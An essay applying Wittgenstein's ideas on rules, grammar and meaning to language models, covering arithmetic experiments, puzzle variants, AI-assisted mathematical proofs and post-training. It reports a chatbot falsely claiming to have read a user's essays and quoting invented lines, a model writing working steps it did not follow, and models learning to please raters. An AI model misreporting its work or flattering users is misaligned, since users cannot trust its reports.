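
Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the new problems directly and 86.9% with its own formula. The smaller Qwen3-8B did almost as well directly, at 90.2%, but solved only 72.0% with its formula, a difference between the models that can't be seen from the direct scores alone.

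The researchers then made the quantities larger, so that the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score with its own formula fell to 43.5%. Llama-3.1-70B, from Meta, fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B had the right formula, it solved 181 with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the large ones.

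Barman and colleagues correctly conclude that a model can have the right formula and still misapply it, but most of the errors seem to be arithmetic. Qwen3-32B was no worse at using its formula than at calculating in general. With the large numbers, it solved only 36.4% of the problems directly, and 45.3% when the researchers listed the quantities but asked for no formula.

The study included no people, so we can only guess how they would do. Without paper, most people would score close to zero if they had to subtract two numbers from a 13-digit number and multiply the result by a fourth number, but we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand the formula. The models could write several hundred words of working, though, so it is fairer to compare them with a person who has paper. That person would probably work slowly but score much higher than 43.5%.

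The researchers also switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and gave it no calculator. They say their results don't show that models would fail under all conditions. They acknowledge that the original problems may have been in the models' training data, and that the prompt listed the quantities that mattered, so the models didn't have to identify them.

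### Adding by the book

In another experiment, the researchers gave the models essentially the rule for addition that children learn at school. The rule is to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest, and repeat with the remaining digits. The models had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero.

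Longer sums give more chances to slip, so accuracy falls with length even if the error rate per column stays the same. Someone who makes a mistake in 2% of columns will get 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of five-digit sums right, and 0.98³⁵ ≈ 49% of 35-digit sums. A steady rate of slips would therefore produce most of Qwen3-32B's fall from 90% to 39%, and Barman and colleagues accept that a genuine rule-follower might get gradually worse in this way. By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-70B should have got about 25% of the longest sums right, but it got none, so a steady rate of slips doesn't explain its decline.

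Qwen3-32B's written steps are much weaker evidence that it goes on correctly than its scores are. It removed the used digits correctly almost every time. But its carries were right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry, and the answer digits it wrote were right in only 14.2%. When adding 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step and its working implied a total of 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

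According to the paper's main text, 24 of the model's 90 correct five-digit sums came from correctly executed steps. Even that count may be too high, because a more lenient check found no correct execution at all, according to an appendix. Over all lengths, only 28 of the model's 594 correct sums matched the total implied by its working.

So Qwen3-32B mostly didn't follow the rule it was given, but it did have some way of adding. It seems to have found the answer first and then made up the steps the prompt required. The rule still helped. On 35-digit sums, the model scored 39% under the rule, compared with 26% when it gave only the answer and 14% when it chose its own steps. Perhaps copying out the shrinking numbers helped it keep track of the columns, but this is a guess.

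### Inside a model that adds

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for this other way of adding. They studied four open models on short problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number was a single token. To see which parts affected the answer, they replaced some of a model's internal values on one problem with its values from another. A small set of components accounted for 96% of the models' performance. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

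Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a little more likely as the answer. Other neurons make other sets of numbers more likely. The number 158 belongs to many of these sets, so it becomes the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and contrast it with both a general algorithm and a memorised table of answers.

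Rough clues can add up to an exact answer. If one clue says that the answer is between 150 and 159 and another says that it ends in 8, it must be 158. Models also seem to represent numbers in a way that suits clues about the last digit. Imagine a clock face with ten hours, on which 6, 16 and 226 all fall on the same spot. The position of a number x on this clock is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{10}\right)$$

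Adding another number turns the hand further round. If the two numbers correspond to angles α and β, the new position follows from the usual formulas, such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

A network that can multiply and subtract these coordinates can find the last digit of a sum without carrying. A clock with a hundred hours would give the last two digits. Engineers call such coordinates Fourier features. Barman and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found features of this kind in language models. Nikankin and colleagues think these features are one part of a more complicated mechanism.

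Better internal features don't necessarily give a model a general method. Barman and colleagues gave a small Llama model extra training that made the last digit of a sum much easier to read from its internal state. A simple probe's accuracy rose from 12.7%, barely above chance, to 84.8%, but the model still failed on numbers longer than those in its training. Labelling each digit with its column worked better. A small Qwen model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits got no sums right at 21 to 24 digits, but with the labels, a model with the same training got 73% right at 21 or 22 digits and 34% at 23 or 24. The labels don't show the model how to carry, so they seem to have helped by giving it a better inductive bias.

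This evidence doesn't by itself show whether a model follows the rule for addition, because people use shortcuts too. Someone who works out 226 − 68 by taking away 70 and adding 2 is still subtracting. Even the school method depends on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and it works for numbers of any length only because a child can apply the table to column after column. A model with good heuristics for numbers up to 1,000 could likewise add long numbers three digits at a time, as long as it kept track of the carries. Qwen3-32B's muddled carries are therefore a better reason than the bag of heuristics to doubt that it has a general method.

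Knowing the mechanism does help to predict where a model will fail. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is no use for adding 35-digit numbers in a single step.

### Goats after the apocalypse

Addition has a fixed rule, but many new cases require noticing that something has changed. Collins and Thorne tested this with the Monty Hall puzzle. A game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. You choose box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show you a goat, and asks whether you want to switch to B. You should, because the chance that the car is in A is still one in three, which leaves a two in three chance that it is in B.

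In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall puzzle with glass doors that let the contestant see the car. ChatGPT still recommended switching. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne suggest that this was probably because people had discussed the puzzle online or because the developers had intervened.

In April 2025 they tried a new version, in which the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models in their panel recommended switching, and none considered that the prizes might have changed in value. All ten people whose answers they counted did, because a survivor might well prefer a goat, for milk or meat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one. One person suggested taking the goat in box C, which would guarantee a goat if the rules allowed it.

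The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The people had just read the original puzzle and its solution, so they had reason to wonder why anyone would add an apocalypse, while the models saw only the new question. Collins and Thorne also left out four human replies, two of which were bare answers that didn't mention goats. The question doesn't specify what the contestant wants, so "switch" is a defensible answer. Still, it is striking that none of the 20 models' replies mentioned what a survivor would want. Someone deciding whether a promise to water plants still holds once the plants are plastic also has to notice how the change affects what people want.

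Collins and Thorne call a related failure "overshadowing". People have written so much about some problems that a model gives the familiar answer even when a small change makes that answer absurd. Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o about a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and it gave a 50% probability that the cat would be alive the next day, as in discussions of Schrödinger's cat. He also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat, in a boat with room for both. The model had the farmer cross back and forth, as in the version with a wolf and a cabbage.

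The pretraining loss helps to explain this. When a text begins like a famous puzzle, the famous answer nearly always follows, so missing the rare exceptions raises a model's loss only slightly. People make this kind of mistake too. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know the ark was Noah's.

### Does the written record explain the improvement?

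Collins and Thorne conclude from these cases that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write down more answers or developers correct the models by hand. They allow that better designs and training also help, but they say that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that the corpus doesn't discuss.

They also predicted that models would handle the apocalypse within a year or two of publication. Publishing the puzzle made it nearly useless as a later test of their thesis, because a model that mentions the goat might have worked it out or might have read about it in their paper.

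Unsolved mathematical problems make a better test, since nobody has written down the answers. The First Proof project came close to such a test in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians published ten problems they had solved but withheld their solutions. One of them, Lauren Williams, said at the time that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap", according to the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that on the project's third set of problems, GPT-6 Astra reached the referees' threshold on seven out of ten, and another system, ProofCouncil, did so on nine.

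AI systems soon solved problems that nobody had solved before. In October, OpenAI released papers with full or partial solutions to 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that only 21% of these results were counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

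These results refute the broad version of Collins and Thorne's thesis. No corpus contained the proofs, and nothing people wrote about the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 seems to explain why AI could suddenly help prove it.

Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on their methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics may qualify, since mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne also say that only time and resources limit hypernormal science, and that it doesn't need creativity. Before someone proved the Riemann hypothesis, few mathematicians would have said that proving it took only time and resources.

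A better defence of their thesis is that the record supplied the methods. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis derives from an argument that Stepanov used on a related problem. Alpöge, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also says that he guided Claude to the right starting point before it "far outpaced" him. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

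This shows how much models depend on what people have written, but it doesn't show that they can't go on correctly in new cases. Applying a known method correctly where nobody has applied it before is a good example of going on, and human mathematicians do it all the time. Sauer himself begins with the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse.

### What a proof checker adds

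Mathematics, unlike most practices, also has software that can check whether a proof is correct. When a proof is written in a language called Lean, for example, a program checks every step. Developers can use a checker like this in post-training by having a model attempt many proofs and rewarding the ones that pass. Unlike the pretraining loss, this reward depends on whether the proof is correct, even if nobody has written anything like it. A model can also use the checker while it works, reading the error messages and trying again.

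The companies publish few details, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress in 2026 came from this kind of training and how much from larger models or more computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi also quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

AI-written proofs that no such program has checked are less reliable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for reviewing proofs, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI papers, though the main conclusions still held. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the repaired proof. Human mathematicians publish mistakes too, and OSVerify itself runs on language models, so language models can also find such mistakes.

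A proof checker can't determine whether a proof answers the question people were asking. In October, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who reviewed the formal version and published it in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. At first the formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

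*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, objects that this kind of existence result doesn't count under the official prize problem unless one also proves more about the theory's properties. The objection concerns what should count as solving the problem, not the logic of the proof, and Lean can't settle that.

Mathematicians still have to judge whether a proof checker is working correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean that meant it could accept invalid proofs. Nobody took this to mean that the rules of logic had changed. This supports Kripke's point that we need some standard outside a machine to say when it has malfunctioned.

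### Where there is no checker

According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the physicist Vishnu Jejjala thinks the Yang–Mills proof shows that models can carry out long, difficult arguments when someone has set the goal and written down the criteria. He says a quantum theory of gravity is different because physicists would first have to choose the right principles.

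Most everyday practices are closer to his second case. If two neighbours disagree about whether a promise to water plants covers plastic ones, no program can check who is right. Developers can ask people to rate a model's answers, but raters disagree, and a fluent answer can persuade them even if it is wrong. Success in mathematics therefore removes one general reason to doubt that models can go beyond the record, but it is weak evidence of how well they do so with promises or manners.

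The surveys of manners are more direct evidence. Models did well on American manners but poorly on how societies differ. A better test would copy First Proof. Researchers could write a few hundred new cases like the plastic plants, ask people from several societies to judge them, and keep both the cases and the judgments private until the models have answered.

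## Does predicting words miss what grammar is for?

If a model passed a test like that, and its judgments about plastic plants and everything else matched people's, a critic could still say that it has learned which moves are correct without learning why anyone makes them. Wittgenstein's remarks about purpose support this objection less than one might expect, even though it sounds like something he would say.

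### Cookery, chess and cheese

Wittgenstein wrote that grammar describes the use of signs but doesn't explain it, or tell us how a language must be built to have a certain effect on people. He said we may call its rules "arbitrary" if we mean only that grammar has no aim besides the aim of the language. Dobler (2011), in *Wittgenstein on Grammar and Grammatical Method*, points out that "describe" can mislead here. Wittgenstein contrasted describing a real house with describing a game or a notation, and on some readings grammar is a description only in the way that a list of the rules of chess is.

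In *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of his notes, Wittgenstein contrasted grammar with cookery. We define cookery by its end, so someone who follows the wrong rules cooks badly. But someone who moves chess pieces by different rules is playing another game rather than playing chess badly. Similarly, someone who uses a word by different rules is talking about something else rather than saying something false about the same thing.

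Wittgenstein thought language was useful, since without it we couldn't build roads and machines. He also said that a game has a point as well as rules. If a board game required players to turn each piece round three times before moving it, we would be surprised and wonder whether the rule was meant to stop them from moving too hastily. He also imagined lumps of cheese that often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Shopkeepers could still weigh them and work out a price, but doing so would lose its point.

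These remarks are compatible. No result proves a rule of grammar right in the way that a good omelette vindicates a recipe, but people keep up a practice such as weighing because it serves some interest of theirs. The complaint that prediction misses what grammar is for could therefore mean at least three things:

1. Prediction misses the ends that people use language for, such as getting help or passing on news.
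2. It misses the point of particular practices, such as weighing cheese.
3. It treats standards of sense as if they were well-confirmed facts.

### Why not say nothing?

In *Wittgenstein says*, a blog post about ChatGPT, the linguist Michael Franke makes an argument about what language is for. He starts from reinforcement learning, in which a programmer chooses a reward and the system learns behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Linguists do something similar when they explain a feature of language by what it is good for. For example, they may say that a language's vowels are spaced out so that listeners can tell them apart.

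Franke asks what would follow if human language had developed under the reward that language models train on, so that people spoke only to make the next word predictable. Their best strategy would be to repeat one word. If everyone always says "ba", a listener who gives "ba" a probability of 1 has a loss of −log 1 = 0, the lowest possible. If speaking takes effort, saying nothing is even better.

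People talk a great deal and often say unexpected things, so being predictable can't be why they talk. Franke concludes that the training objective gives a model no incentive to use language to achieve anything. A model trained this way isn't greeting anyone when it outputs "hi!"

This is a good argument about why people speak, but it doesn't show that a model can't learn why they do. Franke's imaginary speakers can choose what there is to predict, whereas a model in pretraining can't. In terms of the two parts of the loss, the speakers can lower the entropy of the text, but the model can only lower its own divergence from it. A weather forecaster who is paid for accuracy would have an easy life in a place where it never rained. Since she can't choose the weather, she has to learn about pressure and fronts. A model likewise has to predict what people wrote in order to sell cars or console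 friends, and it may do this better if it represents what they were trying to do. (If developers instead rewarded a model for finding its own output predictable, it really could get a perfect score by repeating one word.)

Franke also suggests testing a chatbot by asking it to say nothing. ChatGPT failed this test, but the failure is weak evidence because the chatbot gets a turn after every message and its developers trained it to reply. In principle, a model can end its turn without writing anything.

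### Purposes as hidden causes

A model never observes a writer's purpose, but the purpose affects which words the writer is likely to use. Suppose people post photographs of birdhouses they have built. Half want congratulations and half want criticism. Of those who want congratulations, 30% mention that the birdhouse is a present for their mother, compared with 5% of the others. If a post mentions the present, the probability that its writer wants congratulations rises from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%.

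Now suppose that 90% of replies are congratulations when the writer wants them and 20% when the writer doesn't. Without the clue, the best prediction is that a reply will be congratulations with a probability of 55%. With it, the best prediction is about 80%. In general, if g stands for the possible purposes behind a text c, the probability of the next token w is

$$p(w \mid c) = \sum_g p(g \mid c)\,p(w \mid g, c)$$

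A model doesn't have to calculate this sum explicitly, but keeping track of the likely purpose is one way to lower the loss.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, shows how this can work with a toy encyclopedia. One group of its writers believes one set of statements, a second group believes another, and a third believes both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one writer and no label for the writer's group. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. When the network was partway through a new article, a simple classifier could identify the writer's group from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in a state typical of one group, it produced that group's statements 89% of the time.

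These authors have beliefs but no real purposes. Andreas's next example, an experiment that Radford and colleagues published in 2017, comes closer to involving purpose. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One neuron came to track whether the reviewer was praising or complaining, and matched the ratings with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that neuron's value. In Andreas's account, a model trained on many authors has no single set of beliefs or goals, but it can infer those of a likely author and continue the text accordingly.

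*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested more ordinary purposes by giving six open models messages from people sharing something they had made. The messages came in pairs that ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before showed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. A classifier could identify the purpose from the models' internal states almost perfectly, even in wordings it hadn't trained on. A classifier given only which words occurred did no better than chance. The accuracy from internal states was 99% in the two models that Kwon also tested before post-training, so those models had learned the distinction by predicting words.

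The classifier still got 87–95% right when the sender never stated a preference and only said, for example, that the object was a birthday present or was going in a portfolio. This result is weaker evidence, because the words alone were enough to get 65% right.

The models often didn't act on what they represented. Three of the six offered unwanted feedback in roughly 35–43% of their replies to people who wanted recognition. Kwon then adjusted the internal state of one of them, Qwen-3B, and the share of replies without unwanted feedback rose from 65% to 98%. This suggests the model had the information and failed to use it. But Kwon had to search for an adjustment that worked, which differed from the direction in which the purpose was easiest to read. The experiment also used small models and only two purposes at a time, while most people have several when they write.

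A learner can't determine someone's purpose from behaviour alone, however much it observes. If every outcome were worth the same to a person, all her possible actions would be equally good, so a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour without explaining it. Behaviour also depends on beliefs. A man who walks past a café may not want coffee, or he may want some and think the café is closed.

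A man who waters his neighbour's plants every day may be keeping a promise, may like plants, or may want an excuse to look round the house. In an ordinary week, he does the same thing whatever his reason. If the plants turn out to be plastic, a plant lover has no reason to come back, but a snoop does. A corpus can help a model tell such purposes apart to the extent that people write about these unusual cases or about one another's motives.

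People have this problem with one another too. They manage partly by assuming that others want roughly what they would want themselves, and a model can learn many of these assumptions from what people write. Pretraining rewards a model only for prediction, as the objection says, but the model can still learn much of what language is for.

### Knowing the point of a rule

A model might know what a particular speaker wants and still miss the point of a practice. Wittgenstein observed that drawing a boundary doesn't show what the boundary is for. A fence may keep people out, mark the edge of someone's property, or be part of a game in which players jump over it, and we can't tell which from a map that shows only the fence. Similarly, a list of what people do and don't say doesn't explain why they avoid saying certain things.

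But a corpus contains more than correct moves. People explain why they have a rule, complain about rules that seem pointless, and argue for exceptions. They also write about practices that have lost their point. During hyperinflation, for example, there is little reason to print prices on labels if they will be wrong by evening. This is a real counterpart to Wittgenstein's cheese example, and a model's training text can include accounts of it.

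Testing whether a model has learned the point of a rule requires cases where following the rule's wording would not serve its purpose. An old example from legal philosophy is a railway station sign that forbids dogs. The sign doesn't mention bears, but anyone who understands its purpose would turn away a man with a bear, and might well admit a guide dog. The models that advised survivors of an apocalypse to switch boxes failed a test of this kind because their advice didn't take into account what a prize is for.

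This doesn't show that prediction must miss the point of a practice, because the knowledge needed, such as the fact that goats give milk, is common in writing.

A person can understand why people weigh cheese without wanting a fair price for it. An anthropologist who can't eat cheese, for example, can still understand why a market has scales. It is less clear whether a learner with no interests at all could understand this. If such a learner judged every new case as we do, a critic who thinks understanding requires an interest would have to say what the learner had failed to understand, and why more text about cheese wouldn't supply it.

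### Red and green all over

"Nobody has run a mile in three minutes" is a well-confirmed fact, but we know what it would be like for a runner to do it. We have no idea what an exception to "Nothing is red and green all over" would be like, even though that sentence looks like a fact with more evidence behind it.

*The Autonomy of Grammar*, a talk about Wittgenstein, explains how he came to see the difference. When we call a spot red, we apply the whole system of colour words, which rules out green. Likewise, if we measure a pencil and say it is six inches long, we don't need a second measurement to know that it isn't seven. These exclusions are rules for using the words, just as "One plays patience by oneself" is a rule for using the word "patience".

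Pretraining treats such rules the same way as facts about runners. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) warns against confusing what causes an output with the norms that make it meaningful or correct. That warning is fair, but it doesn't settle whether trained models lose the distinction between what doesn't happen and what makes no sense.

For *Shades of Zero* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman wrote 70 sets of phrases, such as "baking a cake inside an oven", "inside an airfryer", "inside a freezer" and "inside a sigh", meant to be probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable respectively. People called 83% of the inconceivable phrases nonsense, but only 24% of the impossible ones. But when other people rated how likely the events were on a scale from 0 to 100, the two groups averaged 4.2 and 5.0, which was not a statistically significant difference. People's sense of nonsense therefore doesn't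 come simply from how unlikely they think an event is.

Five language models gave the inconceivable endings lower average probabilities than the impossible ones. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text didn't distinguish the two, so the models had learned more than which phrases had occurred. But a probability score puts everything on one scale, where baking a cake inside a sigh is just less likely than baking one inside a freezer, and this is what the critic objects to.

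Models' internal states give somewhat better evidence. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal states on pairs of sentences from different categories and averaged the differences. This gave a direction for each pair of categories, which could then be used to classify sentences from other studies. In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions classified sentences at least as well as the models' probabilities did, and sometimes much better. They also worked on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words.

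This shows that the larger models represent something about sense that their probabilities reflect poorly. It doesn't show that they treat it as a difference in kind, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether people do. The inconceivable phrases also mostly combine a verb with a noun of the wrong type, whereas "red and green all over" has no such mismatch. Wittgenstein gave a harder example: "I have n friends and n² + 2n + 2 = 0." It looks fine, and a reader has to do some algebra to find out that it makes no sense. The equation can be rewritten as (n + 1)² = −1, which has no real solution, so n can't be a number of friends.

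Testing how models respond to apparent counterexamples would be more informative. If someone reports a three-minute mile, people ask who timed it, but if someone reports a ball that is red and green all over, they ask what the speaker means, and whether the ball is striped or changes colour in the light. People write both kinds of reply, so a model can learn when to ask for evidence and when to ask for an explanation. If it does this reliably with new examples, it is using the rule about colours as a standard for what makes sense, whatever statistics it learned the rule from.

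The same sentence can also change from a fact into a standard. In the 1970s, "light travels at 299,792,458 metres per second in a vacuum" reported a measurement that could be off by about a metre per second. In 1983 an international conference redefined the metre so that the figure became exact. Since then, a laboratory that got a different figure would have to conclude that its equipment was at fault. The wording stayed the same, so counting how often people wrote the sentence wouldn't reveal the change. But metrologists wrote at length about the redefinition, and a model can learn from that.

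Even the grammar of colour words may be less fixed than it looks. Also in 1983, Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida used an eye tracker to keep the border between a red and a green stripe still on the viewer's retina. The border faded, and some viewers reported a colour that was reddish and greenish at once, a description that Wittgenstein had thought our grammar excludes. We could say that the experiment refuted him, but his own view favours saying that the viewers had found a use for words that previously had none. When he asked whether grammar's limits on what is possible are arbitrary, he answered that some strings of words look like sentences but we don't know how to do anything with them. The limits can therefore change if we find a use for such a string.

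### What syntax is for

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reviews evidence that models learn much of grammar, in the linguist's sense, from predicting words. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet". Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives the correct verb a higher probability in nearly all such sentences. Researchers have to compare closely matched sentences because probability also depends on things other than grammar. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

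Functional linguists, including Futrell, explain many features of syntax as ways to make communication efficient. For instance, words that help predict each other tend to appear close together, as "brown" and "box" do in "big brown box". This probably makes sentences easier to produce and understand. It also helps a program that predicts the next token. Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 learned English faster than artificial versions whose words had been rearranged by strange but consistent rules. If the functional explanation is right, a model can benefit from how communication has shaped language without representing communication as the purpose of language.

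Followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky dispute this order of explanation. They think we must understand grammar as an abstract structure in the mind before we can explain how people use it. Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *Universal Grammar*, sets out their argument that children must be born with some of its principles. English speakers can shorten "Kim is happy" to "Kim's happy", but they don't shorten "Kim is happier than Tim is" to "Kim is happier than Tim's". Nobody teaches children this, and they don't seem to try out the wrong form. Moyal-Sharrock replies that grammar lies in practices, not in the brain. She suggests that children avoid "than Tim's" because it sounds like a possessive and they never hear anyone use it to mean "than Tim is".

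The possessive can't be the whole explanation, because "Kim is happier than I'm" is just as bad and nobody would take "I'm" for a possessive. Her point about what children hear is better, and language models support it to some extent, since they learn complicated syntax without any built-in rules of grammar. But models need vastly more text than a child hears, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge, so children may have some advantage that models lack, though it needn't be an innate grammar.

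*Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) argues that the point of Chomsky's early attack on statistics was that a probability model can't explain how people learn a language unless it comes with an account of how they generalise beyond what they have heard. It is still reasonable to ask for that account, and a model's low loss doesn't provide it.

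Language models' success with syntax has led some researchers to say that the models master the form of language but not its function. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, doubts that the usual tests show this. Someone with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, may struggle with sentences and still compose music or solve logic puzzles. But tests of a model's reasoning usually come as text, so when a model fails, it is hard to tell whether the reasoning or the wording was the problem.

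### What post-training aims at

Post-training changes Franke's argument because it rewards a model for more than matching text. In a common form of preference training, developers adjust the model to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{divergence from the earlier model}$$

The reward is usually an estimate of how much people would like a response. The other term keeps the model's output close to what it would have written before this training, and a larger β keeps it closer. The model no longer does best by staying silent, because people who ask a question usually dislike getting no answer.

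Franke accepts this but thinks it makes only a small difference, because being a helpful assistant is just one of many language-games. He is right that people use language for far more than that. But when developers reward a model for writing code that passes tests, they judge the code by its results, which makes writing it more like cookery than chess, in Wittgenstein's terms.

Developers may reward results that users don't want. Code can pass every test and still fail when customers use it. Kwon's chatbots sounded helpful when they offered feedback, but the sender only wanted someone to be pleased about the birdhouse. Post-training could have caused this if raters generally prefer replies that offer to do something, but Kwon didn't establish whether it did.

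A reward also isn't the same as an aim. If developers reward a chatbot for answers that people like, it may learn to tell the truth, because people usually like true answers, or it may learn to please them. Its aim has to be inferred from its behaviour, and both aims usually lead to the same answer. Cases in which the user would rather not hear the truth help to tell the two apart.

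## Does a language model take part in the practices it has learned from?

Even if post-training has given a chatbot something like the aim of keeping its promises, it might not be making a promise when it outputs "I promise". Similarly, an understudy can know a part by heart and want to play it without being in the play. Wittgenstein wrote about machines several times, and his remarks partly support both sides.

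### Reading machines and accidental sums

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that we train people, or creatures of some other kind, as reading machines that say written words aloud, whether or not they understand them. One pupil, before any training, happens to make the right sound for a word, and the teacher dismisses it as an accident. The pupil then gets more and more words right, until the teacher says that he can read. Wittgenstein says it makes no sense in this case to ask which word the pupil read first, unless we adopt a definition, such as the first word in a run of fifty correct ones. We might say that a pianola began to read when someone connected certain parts. But when we say that the pupil can now read, we are describing how he reacts to written words, not a mechanism inside him.

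A program could read by this standard, but the standard is low because Wittgenstein deliberately left understanding out of it. Later in the book he asks whether a machine could think, and then whether it could be in pain. He considers the objection that a machine surely can't think, and denies that this is an empirical statement. He says that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think, though he adds that we also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits.

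This is a remark about the grammar (in his sense) of "think", so it doesn't predict what engineers can build. It doesn't exclude chatbots either, since in conversation they are far more like people than any machine of his day. But the dolls are a reason for caution, because a child who comforts a doll is copying how people comfort one another, and we don't conclude that the doll was upset. In *Alone Together*, Beran mentions a similar argument by Williams, that relating to chatbots as persons is "parasitic" on people's attitude towards each other.

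In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident. An animal walks across the keys, and the machine multiplies 25 by 20. He doubts that this is mathematics, because he thinks it essential that people also use mathematical signs "in mufti" (civilian clothes), outside calculation. Similarly, moving chairs from one arrangement to another isn't a logical inference if the arrangements have no other use in language.

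People often use a chatbot's words in mufti, that is, in everyday activities. For example, a builder might ask a chatbot for 25 × 20 and then order 500 bricks. But the builder orders the bricks, not the chatbot. Wittgenstein's remark is therefore a reason to count the chatbot's words as part of a practice, but not yet a reason to count the chatbot as taking part in it. Much of the recent debate is easier to follow if we treat these as separate questions.

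### Words without a speaker

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines that she had never written. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that we can call this reply false only if it means something. They set out three claims that can't all be true:

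1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Writing is meaningful only if whatever produced it intended to communicate.
3. Chatbots don't intend to communicate.

Stone and Stojnić give up the claim that meaning requires an intention to communicate, because it fails even for people. They imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly say she followed his instructions, although he never intended to tell her anything.

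Hattiangadi and Schoubye keep the link between meaning and intention, and conclude in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that chatbots' sentences mean nothing. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how people use chatbots. Stone and Stojnić mention the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 to find a holiday camp for his children and enrolled them in one from its list. A sceptic can reply that Klein supplied the meaning himself, as someone might read a message in the clouds.

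In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a logic student called Luke texts you the same sentence. Gödel proved this, not Peano, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone. They explain that Luke can refer to Peano, even though the one thing he believes about him is wrong, because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

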